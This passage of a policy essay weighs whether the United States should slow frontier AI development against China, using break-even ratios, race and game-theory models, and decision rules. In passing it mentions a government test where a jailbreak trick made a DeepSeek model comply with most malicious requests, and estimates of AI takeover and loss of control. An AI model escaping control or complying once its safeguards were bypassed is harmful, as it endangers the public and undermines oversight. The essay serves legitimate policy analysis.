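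A lead could also bring military power quickly. Factories take years to build, but Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new model's abilities within weeks. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds weaknesses in software and links them into attacks. The company released it to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China could have searched American infrastructure for the same kinds of weakness before anyone had repaired them. Anthropic adds that AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI may produce a lead in many other fields.

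Bauschard quotes Amodei agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world, because China could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with drones. Vice President Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services, and that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

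Staying ahead may also reduce extinction-level risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on superintelligence reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of that lead for safety work at the critical moment. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and it doubts that Chinese laboratories would be careful. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That result is good evidence about misuse by criminals and terrorists but weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model that refuses malicious requests can still pursue goals of its own.

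These arguments make a strong case against falling far behind, but they don't show that a country has to move as fast as it can. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If competition goes on indefinitely, a few months' delay matters less than it would in a contest that one side could win permanently.

### Would a lead in AI bring dominance?

A sprint of that kind requires what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological lead large enough for "complete world domination". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain this advantage. AGI usually means AI that matches the most capable humans in every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning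 behind the belief. AGI would automate most labour, including research, which would lead to rapid growth in wealth and technology, and then to military superiority.

They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If the winner lacked a decisive advantage, they add, losing would be much less terrible, because the other countries could resist together and perhaps catch up. Spies might also steal the technology before the leader could exploit it.

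Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, since a country that can destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems, even ones designed by a superintelligence, but nobody can test either view in advance.

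Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that "leading in AI" is too vague to support Amodei's conclusion. One country might have the best model while the other has better robots, or uses AI in more of its factories and government offices. He suggests asking whether an advantage works outside the laboratory, whether it defeats the other side's defences, and whether it outlasts the next release. Chinese software that could disable American weapons without being detected would meet these criteria, unlike a slightly higher score on a general test.

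Drones also need minerals, motors, energy and factories. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that China will dominate most of the advanced industries that national power depends on unless Western policy changes. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models one to two years behind America's, spends about ten years catching up in chips, and meanwhile builds AI into robots, drones and missiles.

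If factories matter more than models, slowing frontier research weakens the United States less. But China might then gain a lasting advantage even if American laboratories ran at full speed. In that case, the worrying rules would be those that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI. Alexander's example is a 2024 Colorado law that required schools, hospitals and employers to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Anthropic considers model quality more important than adoption, but agrees that wider use in China could outweigh a somewhat better American model.

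Such doubts should lower *b*. In the worked example, the restriction that left us with a 70% chance of leading reduced catastrophe risk by 2 points and increased strategic loss by 12, so the break-even ratio was 6. If only one in three rival victories led to lasting dominance, strategic loss would increase by 4 points and the ratio would be 2.

But that calculation leaves *a* unchanged, which is right only for some of the doubts. Bauschard notices that Amodei describes AI that might escape human control, but assumes that the same AI will obey China's government. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake, because someone who thinks AI will never be powerful enough to overthrow a nuclear state should also think it less likely to overthrow humanity. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is too weak to do either. The 2 points and the 12 points are then averages over weak AI, where both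 are zero, and strong AI, where they are 4 and 24. The ratio is still 6. General doubts about AI's power therefore leave the ratio unchanged, but doubts about whether a government could exploit that power, because of spies, nuclear deterrence or a lack of factories, do lower the cost of a slowdown.

### What China appears to want

A Chinese lead is less dangerous if China's leaders are not trying to use AI to dominate the world. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to practical use, from chips to finished applications, rather than to achieve AGI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI.

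Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They write that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry.

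A government with a secret programme would also deny having one, so China's actions are better evidence than its statements. Alexander argues that leaders who expected superintelligence soon would not calmly accept models one to two years behind. But Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips, and to Chinese strategists who see AI as the way to overtake the American military. Both sets of evidence fit a government that wants AI for economic and military strength but doesn't expect any single model to decide the competition.

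Chinese companies sound more worried about falling behind than confident of winning. Executives at leading laboratories name the chip shortage as a chief constraint, and an executive at a large cloud company said access to American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic collected these remarks to support export controls, but they match the estimates of China's computing power. They also suggest that a modest American slowdown would not immediately put China ahead.

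### The dangers of competing at full speed

The cost of a slowdown depends on what would happen without one, and the United States may lose its lead over China anyway. The AI Futures Project warns that if American laboratories race to superhuman AI with their present security, China may steal it immediately afterwards. A slowdown that gave laboratories time to improve their security might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most.

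Rendall and colleagues argue against Aschenbrenner that winning is also dangerous, because an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They also object to his hope that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, since the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

They treat war as a separate risk of the race. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, which tempts governments to hand nuclear decisions to machines. Several governments have promised not to do this. But the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for launching its missiles, known as the "dead hand", and a weaker state that saw itself losing ground might want something similar. An AI system might overlook things that people grasp intuitively, or an enemy might deceive it. Nobody can count AI capabilities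 as they count missiles, so governments would also find it harder to judge who was stronger, and two countries could each enter a war expecting to win.

A large American lead might even provoke an attack. If China's leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they might strike first, or move against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Bauschard says they would see an overwhelming lead as a "closing window". Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily reckless. But they think an attack becomes much more likely if one side sees the other's AI rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of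 nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in power than self-improving AI could bring.

These dangers belong in the break-even test as part of *c*, the other costs and benefits of a restriction. Suppose that full speed adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a major war, and that such a war would be five times as bad as a strategic loss. Avoiding that added risk is worth as much as reducing the chance of strategic loss by 5 points. For the restriction that cuts our chance of leading to 70%, the break-even ratio then falls from 6 to 3.5. But a slowdown could also raise the chance of war. If it brought the two countries level, the balance of power would be harder to read, and an American government that saw its lead disappearing might itself be tempted to strike first. If the slowdown added a point to the chance of war, the ratio would rise from 6 to 8.5.

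## How does the rival's reaction change the answer?

Assigning a fixed probability to strategic loss ignores how the rival might respond. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of such reasoning. Suppose the United States could soon build superintelligence, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if China would build superintelligence mainly because it feared an American project, a visible American halt might cut the 20% to 5%, making it safer to hold back.

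The same is true of the worked example, in which a restriction halves our risk of catastrophe, lowers our chance of leading from 85% to 70% and has a break-even ratio of 6. If the rival responds by also adopting a restriction, its risk halves to 10% and our chance of leading returns to 85%. Compared with no restriction, the total risk of catastrophe falls from 11.5% to 5.75%, the chance of strategic loss rises only from 12% to 13.5%, and the break-even ratio is about 0.3. If the rival instead speeds up to take advantage of our restriction, and its chance of leading rises to 40% and its risk of catastrophe to 30%, the total risk is 15%. That is higher than with no restriction, so no severity ratio can justify the policy.

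### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Most of the debate about AI races concerns two simple games that look alike but have different equilibria.

The RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) can produce both. Two identical countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety, without knowing what the other has chosen. One of them is certain to build AGI first and get a benefit *A*, while the other gets a benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates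 has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. If the cost of acceleration is only 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with ours first in each pair.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep to baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **We accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

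We do better by accelerating whether the rival holds back (7 rather than 6) or accelerates (5 rather than 3). The rival is in the same position, so this is a *prisoner's dilemma*: both sides accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back.

If the cost of acceleration is 4, the payoffs change.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep to baseline** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
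| **We accelerate** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Accelerating against a cautious rival now brings us 4 instead of 6, so neither side wants to break a mutual slowdown. But mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 2. This is a *trust game*, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will keep hunting the stag if they expect the other to do the same.

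A country can expect to gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating alone, which is 2 in this example. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c*, and a trust game if it is smaller. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to punish cheating, because each side would cheat even if it knew the other was complying. In a trust game, it only has to convince each side that the other is complying.

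In both cases, a country gains nothing by slowing down alone, however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues assume that acceleration by one country is as dangerous as acceleration by both, so a country that slows down alone makes nobody safer. They note that a different assumption would change the game.

### Would a country build superintelligence if its rival had stopped?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that the first country to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

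Katzke and Futerman reply that if the racers' assumptions are right, racing is extremely dangerous. Like Rendall and colleagues, they fear a pre-emptive attack and tyranny at home, but they derive these dangers from those assumptions. For example, security strong enough to stop spies would give a rival more reason to attack, because it could no longer steal the technology. And an AI would probably have to improve very quickly to outclass all other countries' systems, which would leave little time to develop controls. They conclude that neither country would want to build superintelligence if it believed the other would not.

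This is a good answer to people who expect superintelligence to decide everything. But the dangers of a race don't alone make it a trust game, because both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race in a prisoner's dilemma too. It is a trust game only if each country would stop once it knew its rival had stopped. A government might still go ahead if it put the chance of losing control at 1% and expected victory to make it secure forever.

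*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, works out when a government would go ahead. If the rival has stopped, building superintelligence brings either victory or doom, and not building it leaves things as they are. A country should therefore stop too if

Chance of doom > value of victory ÷ (value of victory + badness of doom)

If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race is a trust game once the chance of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. These thresholds don't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, since a rival that has stopped cannot win.

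We can convert this into a severity ratio. The essay assumes that losing is as bad as victory is good, so if victory is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and a doom nine times as bad as losing is worth −9. Doom is then 10 units worse than victory and losing is 2 units worse, so the severity ratio is 5. In general, the race is a trust game if the severity ratio exceeds 1 divided by twice the chance of doom. At a 5% chance of doom, the ratio has to exceed 10.

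The result applies only to an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. Amodei proposes that companies build it more slowly, in which case somebody still wins.

### How much safety do rivals give up?

Countries and companies can also trade a little safety for a little speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster. The teams may reach an equilibrium gradually, with each lowering its safety slightly in response to the others.

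How far they go depends on their *enmity*, which measures how bad each team considers a rival's safe victory compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad, and at 0.5 the rival's victory is half as bad. The severity ratio is therefore 1 divided by the enmity.

The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas, assuming that the largest possible gap in skill gives as much of an advantage in the race as giving up all safety precautions.

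| Teams | Severity ratio | Teams know nobody's skill, even their own | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These results show how the risk changes, but they are not forecasts. The risk falls as disaster becomes worse relative to losing, and it rises as more teams take part. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it also rises when teams learn about their own skill or each other's.

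If everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead multiplied by the severity ratio, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 if the ratio is 2 and complete safety if the ratio is 5. The leader can take these precautions because the runner-up also fears a disaster and, beyond a certain point, would rather let the leader win safely than take the risks needed to overtake.

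The finding about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model, two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ compete, and the first state's chance of winning is

e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If it is zero, the winner is random, and if it is very large, the higher score always wins, as in the earlier model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover a large gap, which reduces the pressure to cut corners, or a small one, which increases it. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Publishing reliable estimates of what American and Chinese AI can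 do should therefore reduce the risk, as long as a country slightly behind still has a fair chance of winning.

Bad information about a rival can keep a race going. American scientists kept working on the atomic bomb partly because they did not know how far Germany had got, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support it had he known the Germans would fail.

A rival just behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is far behind or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology before it catches up, but one that is close behind and very hostile will cut corners to try to overtake the leader. If relations between the United States and China are that hostile, an American lead of a few months might tempt China to take this risk.

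Companies within one country race each other too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm that dropped out as hard as one that stayed in, so a firm "may as well participate".

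Under this model, a restriction at home could be worth more than its value in the break-even test, for two reasons. First, a rule that binds all American companies relieves each of pressure from the others, whatever China does. Second, if one competitor credibly commits to going slower, the others slow down too. The second result is about firms, and governments may respond differently.

In the model, limiting computing power, and so each firm's resources, lowers the risk if there are more firms than the critical number. If there are fewer, it raises the risk, because firms with less to spend cut back on safety. Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research might avoid this problem because it directly controls how firms divide resources between speed and safety.

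### When would a pause serve a country's own interests?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) combine several of these elements in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to find out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

In their model, two countries each choose to pause or to race. A country that pauses takes every precaution, so any superintelligence it builds is completely safe. Even if both countries pause, one of them eventually wins. A country that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, so its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

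A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *s*₁ is our safety level and *s*₂ is the rival's, our expected payoff is

P(we win) × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + P(rival wins) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*]

A catastrophe is worse than a safe win by 1 + *C*, and a safe loss is worse than a safe win by *W*, so the severity ratio is (1 + *C*)/*W*.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

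1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the size of the lead and σ measures how much luck matters. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in the formula, so σ works like the reverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' *m*. A country that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With σ at 0.1, the boost is 1.5, and the racing country beats an equally capable rival 82% of the time.

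For two equally capable countries, the formulas give these results.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that we lose safely |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 15% | 42.5% |
| We pause, rival races | 12.3% | 69.5% |
| We race, rival pauses | 12.3% | 18.2% |
| Both pause | 0% | 50% |

If the rival races regardless, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points and raises the chance of strategic loss by 27 points, so the break-even ratio is about 9.9. If the rival pauses, pausing too lowers the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points and raises the chance of strategic loss by 31.8 points, for a ratio of about 2.6. If both countries switch from racing to pausing together, the ratio is 0.5.

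The paper states its thresholds in terms of *C*, but we can rewrite them as severity ratios. Let *P* be a country's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. The country should pause if its rival pauses when

*R* ≥ (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* ÷ (1 − *s*)

and pause even if its rival races when

*R* ≥ *s* × (e^(*B*) − 1) × *P* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The next table gives the thresholds from these formulas. If both countries make the same choice and σ is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.2 gives it an 88% chance.

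| Lead and luck | Leader pauses if rival pauses | Leader pauses even if rival races | Laggard pauses if rival pauses | Laggard pauses even if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead, σ = 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| Lead of 0.1, σ = 0.1 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 14.4 |
| Lead of 0.2, σ = 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| No lead, σ = 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The leader needs less persuading to pause than the laggard because it will probably win anyway, so racing adds less to its chances. When luck matters more, as in the last row, cutting corners is a less reliable way to win, and both sides pause more readily.

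Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The table shows the severity ratios at which each world occurs when σ is 0.1 and both countries have the same ratio.

| World | Stable outcome | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 2.6 | Below 3.8 | Below 2.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 2.6–9.9 | 3.8–5.3 | Does not occur |
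| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | Does not occur | 2.4–4.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 9.9 | Above 5.3 | Above 4.6 |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma. At any severity ratio above 1, both countries would be better off if both paused, but at low ratios each still gains by racing. Subversion requires a lead of more than about 0.13. With a lead that large, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to be careful, while the laggard races because that is its only good chance to overtake.

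People who disagree about how bad extinction is will therefore disagree about which game the two countries are playing. Someone who expects Chinese dominance to be permanent and to halve the value of life has a severity ratio of 2, and with no lead sees a prisoner's dilemma and should expect both countries to race. Someone who gives permanent dominance a 10% chance has a ratio of roughly 20 to 90 and should want a pause even if China races. The trust game lies between these views, and a government that counts only people alive today might well fall there, with a ratio of roughly 2 to 10.

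A government also has to guess whether the rival would follow. Suppose both countries are racing, neither has a lead, and we pause.

| Chance that the rival follows our pause | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 6.3 |
| 25% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0.5 |

Even a one-in-four chance that the rival copies the pause lowers the ratio by more than half. A pause can therefore be worthwhile even if the rival is unlikely to copy it, and anything that makes copying more likely is valuable.

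### How far can we trust the thresholds?

The thresholds depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In their model, the speed a country gains by racing also depends on this number. If racing carries only a 5% risk, the speed boost is smaller, and the thresholds with no lead become 3.9 and 6.2. But risk and speed need not move together, since a laboratory might save a lot of time by skipping tests that would have found nothing. The table keeps the boost at 1.5 and changes only the risk.

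| Risk of catastrophe if the winner raced | Pause if rival pauses | Pause even if rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 7.8 | 33 |
| 1% | 39 | 172 |

Whether to pause when the rival keeps racing depends on how dangerous AI is as well as on how bad extinction would be. If the chance of an AI takeover is 45%, as Greenblatt estimates it is if companies keep racing, nearly anyone should favour a pause even if the rival races. At the 5% median from the 2023 survey, a pause that the rival ignores is worthwhile only if extinction is more than 33 times as bad as losing.

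Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause removes all of the risk. If it caused the same slowdown but left a 5% risk of catastrophe, the thresholds with no lead would rise from 2.6 and 9.9 to 3.7 and 14.8. If it left a 10% risk, they would be 7.0 and 29.6. A delay of some months will probably leave much of the risk in place, but it would also cause less of a slowdown than a full pause, which lowers the thresholds.

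The model gives both countries the same view of the danger, although an agreement would have to create that shared view, among other things. Suppose instead that our severity ratio is 12 and the rival's is 2, and that neither country has a lead. We would pause whatever the rival did, and the rival would race whatever we did. We would then have a 69.5% chance of losing safely and would still face a 12.3% risk of catastrophe. By our own values, that is slightly better than racing but far worse than a mutual pause. We would gain much more by persuading the rival's leaders that the danger was real than by changing our own policy.

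Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising. They point to open letters from experts, public opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the network of national safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and the official actions predate Trump's dismissal of the danger in September 2026. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned this risk in a speech, but adds that the remark is hard for an outsider to interpret.

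*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concludes from its model that critics are wrong to say a moratorium is necessarily against a state's interests. It does not claim that the model predicts states will pause or shows that current conditions favour a pause. The calculations above support the paper's conclusion, but they equally show that a moratorium is not necessarily in a state's interests.

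### What if the countries can respond to each other over time?

In the model so far, each country chooses once, but real governments can watch each other and change course. Abraham and colleagues also studied a game with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Both countries start at the baseline pace. If either accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

The first payoff table, the prisoner's dilemma, shows why this can work. Ignoring what the countries earn from AI before AGI arrives, a country that never cheats can expect 6. A country that cheats gets 7 if AGI arrives in the same round, before the rival can respond. If AGI arrives later, both countries are accelerating and each gets 5. Cheating therefore has a higher expected payoff only if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds is above 50%. But if both countries knew which round would be the last, they would cheat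 in that round. Knowing this, they would also cheat in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

Income before AGI can affect whether countries hold back. If a country's companies earn much more by accelerating while a rival holds back, the country is more tempted to cheat. Cooperation is easier to sustain if both countries earn more when they both hold back than when they both race, perhaps because holding back leads to fewer accidents.

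Other models of races over time reach different conclusions. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, models a race in which either side can move at any moment and each fears that the other will move first. He uses this model to explain why the United States and China are speeding up even though both acknowledge the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

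The speed of AI progress may determine which of these is closer to the truth. In Abraham and colleagues' game, we can think of a round as the time a rival takes to notice cheating and respond. Suppose that takes three months, and the chance that AGI arrives in that time is 10%. A side that cheats can then expect 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, which is less than the 6 it would get from complying. If faster AI research raises the chance to 60%, it can expect 6.2 from cheating. Cheating would therefore be most tempting late in the race, when AIs do most of the research, which is also when Kokotajlo thinks a month of delay would be most valuable.

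## Which decision rule applies when the probabilities are unknown?

The break-even test needs probabilities, and estimates of them differ so widely that some people think governments should use another rule. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Several rules for decisions under *Knightian uncertainty* need less information than expected value does, but for AI their answers depend heavily on which scenarios are included. Expected value does not need exact probabilities, since a rough judgement that one scenario is at least a tenth as likely as another can be enough to choose a policy.

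### Four rules on one table

Suppose a government can either race or slow down. A safe lead is worth 0, a strategic loss −10 and extinction −100, so the severity ratio is 10. The result depends on which of three states the world is in.

| State of the world | Race | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is hard to control, and the rival would also slow down | −100 | 0 |
| 2. AI is controllable, and the rival races | 0 | −10 |
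| 3. AI is hard to control, and the rival races regardless | −100 | −100 |

A government that follows *maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here both options can end in extinction, so they tie.

Under *minimax regret*, the government picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. Racing has a regret of 100 in state 1, slowing has a regret of 10 in state 2, and neither has any in state 3, where nothing would have helped. The government therefore chooses slowing.

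The break-even test uses the expected value rule. The fourth rule is Gregory Kavka's *disaster avoidance principle*, under which the government picks the option with the lower chance of any disaster, large or small. In the next table, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of the three states.

| Rule | Race | Slow down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −100 | −100 | Tie |
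| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 100 | 10 | Slow down |
| Expected value | −100*p*₁ − 100*p*₃ | −10*p*₂ − 100*p*₃ | Slow down if *p*₁ is more than a tenth of *p*₂ |
| Disaster avoidance (chance of any disaster) | *p*₁ + *p*₃ | *p*₂ + *p*₃ | Slow down only if *p*₁ is more than *p*₂ |

If state 1 has a probability of 10% and state 2 has 40%, expected value favours slowing and disaster avoidance favours racing.

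The maximin tie comes entirely from state 3, where the government's choice makes no difference. Without that state, the worst outcomes would be −100 for racing and −10 for slowing, and maximin would favour slowing. It seems odd that a state where both options do equally badly should affect the choice between them. Expected value avoids this because it satisfies the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should still prefer A after mixing each with the same third gamble. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) calls this perhaps the most controversial axiom of expected utility theory, and many of the alternatives drop it. A government could also break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which favours slowing.

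Minimax regret has different weaknesses. It favours slowing whenever state 1 is on the list, even if that state has a one-in-a-billion chance. Adding an option can also change how the rule ranks the existing ones. Suppose the government could sabotage the rival's data centres, which would prevent extinction in state 3 but start a ruinous war in state 2. Racing and slowing would then each have a regret of 100 in state 3, and the rule could no longer rank one above the other, even if nobody seriously considered sabotage.

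Another rule is to treat all the states as equally likely, which favours slowing here. But the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. If the analyst split state 2 into eleven versions, according to how the rival used its lead, and gave each the same weight as state 1, the rule would favour racing.

### Kavka's defence of nuclear deterrence

Kavka devised his rule in a 1980 paper that asked, on utilitarian grounds, whether a superpower should practise nuclear deterrence. He thought that deterrence risked nuclear war and that giving it up risked domination by the other superpower, a lesser disaster but a more likely one. People who race to build AI often see their choice the same way.

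Kavka argued that neither expected utility nor maximin could plausibly settle a choice of this kind. Expected utility requires numbers that nobody had. Maximin requires no numbers, but it ignores the chooser's knowledge that the graver disaster is less likely.

Kavka, as McMahan quotes him, used "two-dimensional uncertainty" for a situation in which the chooser has no reliable figures for the probabilities or values of the outcomes, but is confident about which is more likely and which is worse. Kavka held that it is then rational to minimise the chance of any disaster. He believed that war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after unilateral disarmament, and concluded that deterrence was permissible.

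Kavka's rule is appealing if both disasters would destroy most of what people care about, because avoiding both then matters more than making sure that any disaster is the milder one. A restriction passes the rule only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of strategic loss, which is the same as setting the severity ratio in the break-even test at 1.

In the worked example, the chance of at least one disaster is 23.5% without a restriction. A restriction that cuts our chance of leading to 80% raises the chance of disaster to 24%, and one that cuts our chance of leading to 70% raises it to 33.5%. Under Kavka's rule, we should therefore reject both, although anyone who thinks extinction is even 1.2 times as bad as strategic loss should accept the first. If the rival copies the second restriction, our chance of leading returns to 85% and the chance of disaster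 falls to 19.25%, so under the rule we should accept it.

McMahan's first reply was that Kavka compared too few probabilities. Deterrence might fail to prevent Soviet domination, and nuclear war might still happen after disarmament. Suppose deterrence carried a 10% chance of war and an 8% chance of domination, while disarmament carried a 1% chance of war and a 15% chance of domination. War under deterrence would be less likely than domination after disarmament, as Kavka assumed, but disarmament would have the lower total chance of disaster, 16% against 18%. Someone who knows only how the probabilities rank cannot add them up, so she may not be able to tell which policy the rule favours.

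A country that races to develop AI can still lose the race, perhaps because a rival steals its models. Comparing extinction from racing only with strategic loss from slowing therefore makes racing look safer than it is, because it leaves out strategic loss from racing.

McMahan's other reply uses a concession of Kavka's. Kavka wrote that if nuclear war were likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and limiting the size of the disaster would matter far more. Kavka thought the probability was low, while McMahan thought it was significant. Greenblatt's estimate of a 45% chance of AI takeover in a continued race is high enough to raise the same doubt about using Kavka's rule for AI. The rule is better suited to someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects a rival's victory to be permanent and nearly as bad as extinction.

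### Lackey's fifteen-to-one argument

The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought that people could do more than rank the outcomes by how bad they were. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) summarises an argument he had published three years earlier, which compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides would fire, with a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. The two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives are the main measure, deterrence is the better policy only if it makes a two-sided war less than a fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack would be after disarmament. Lackey did not believe it did, so he condemned deterrence on the same utilitarian grounds that Kavka had used to defend it.

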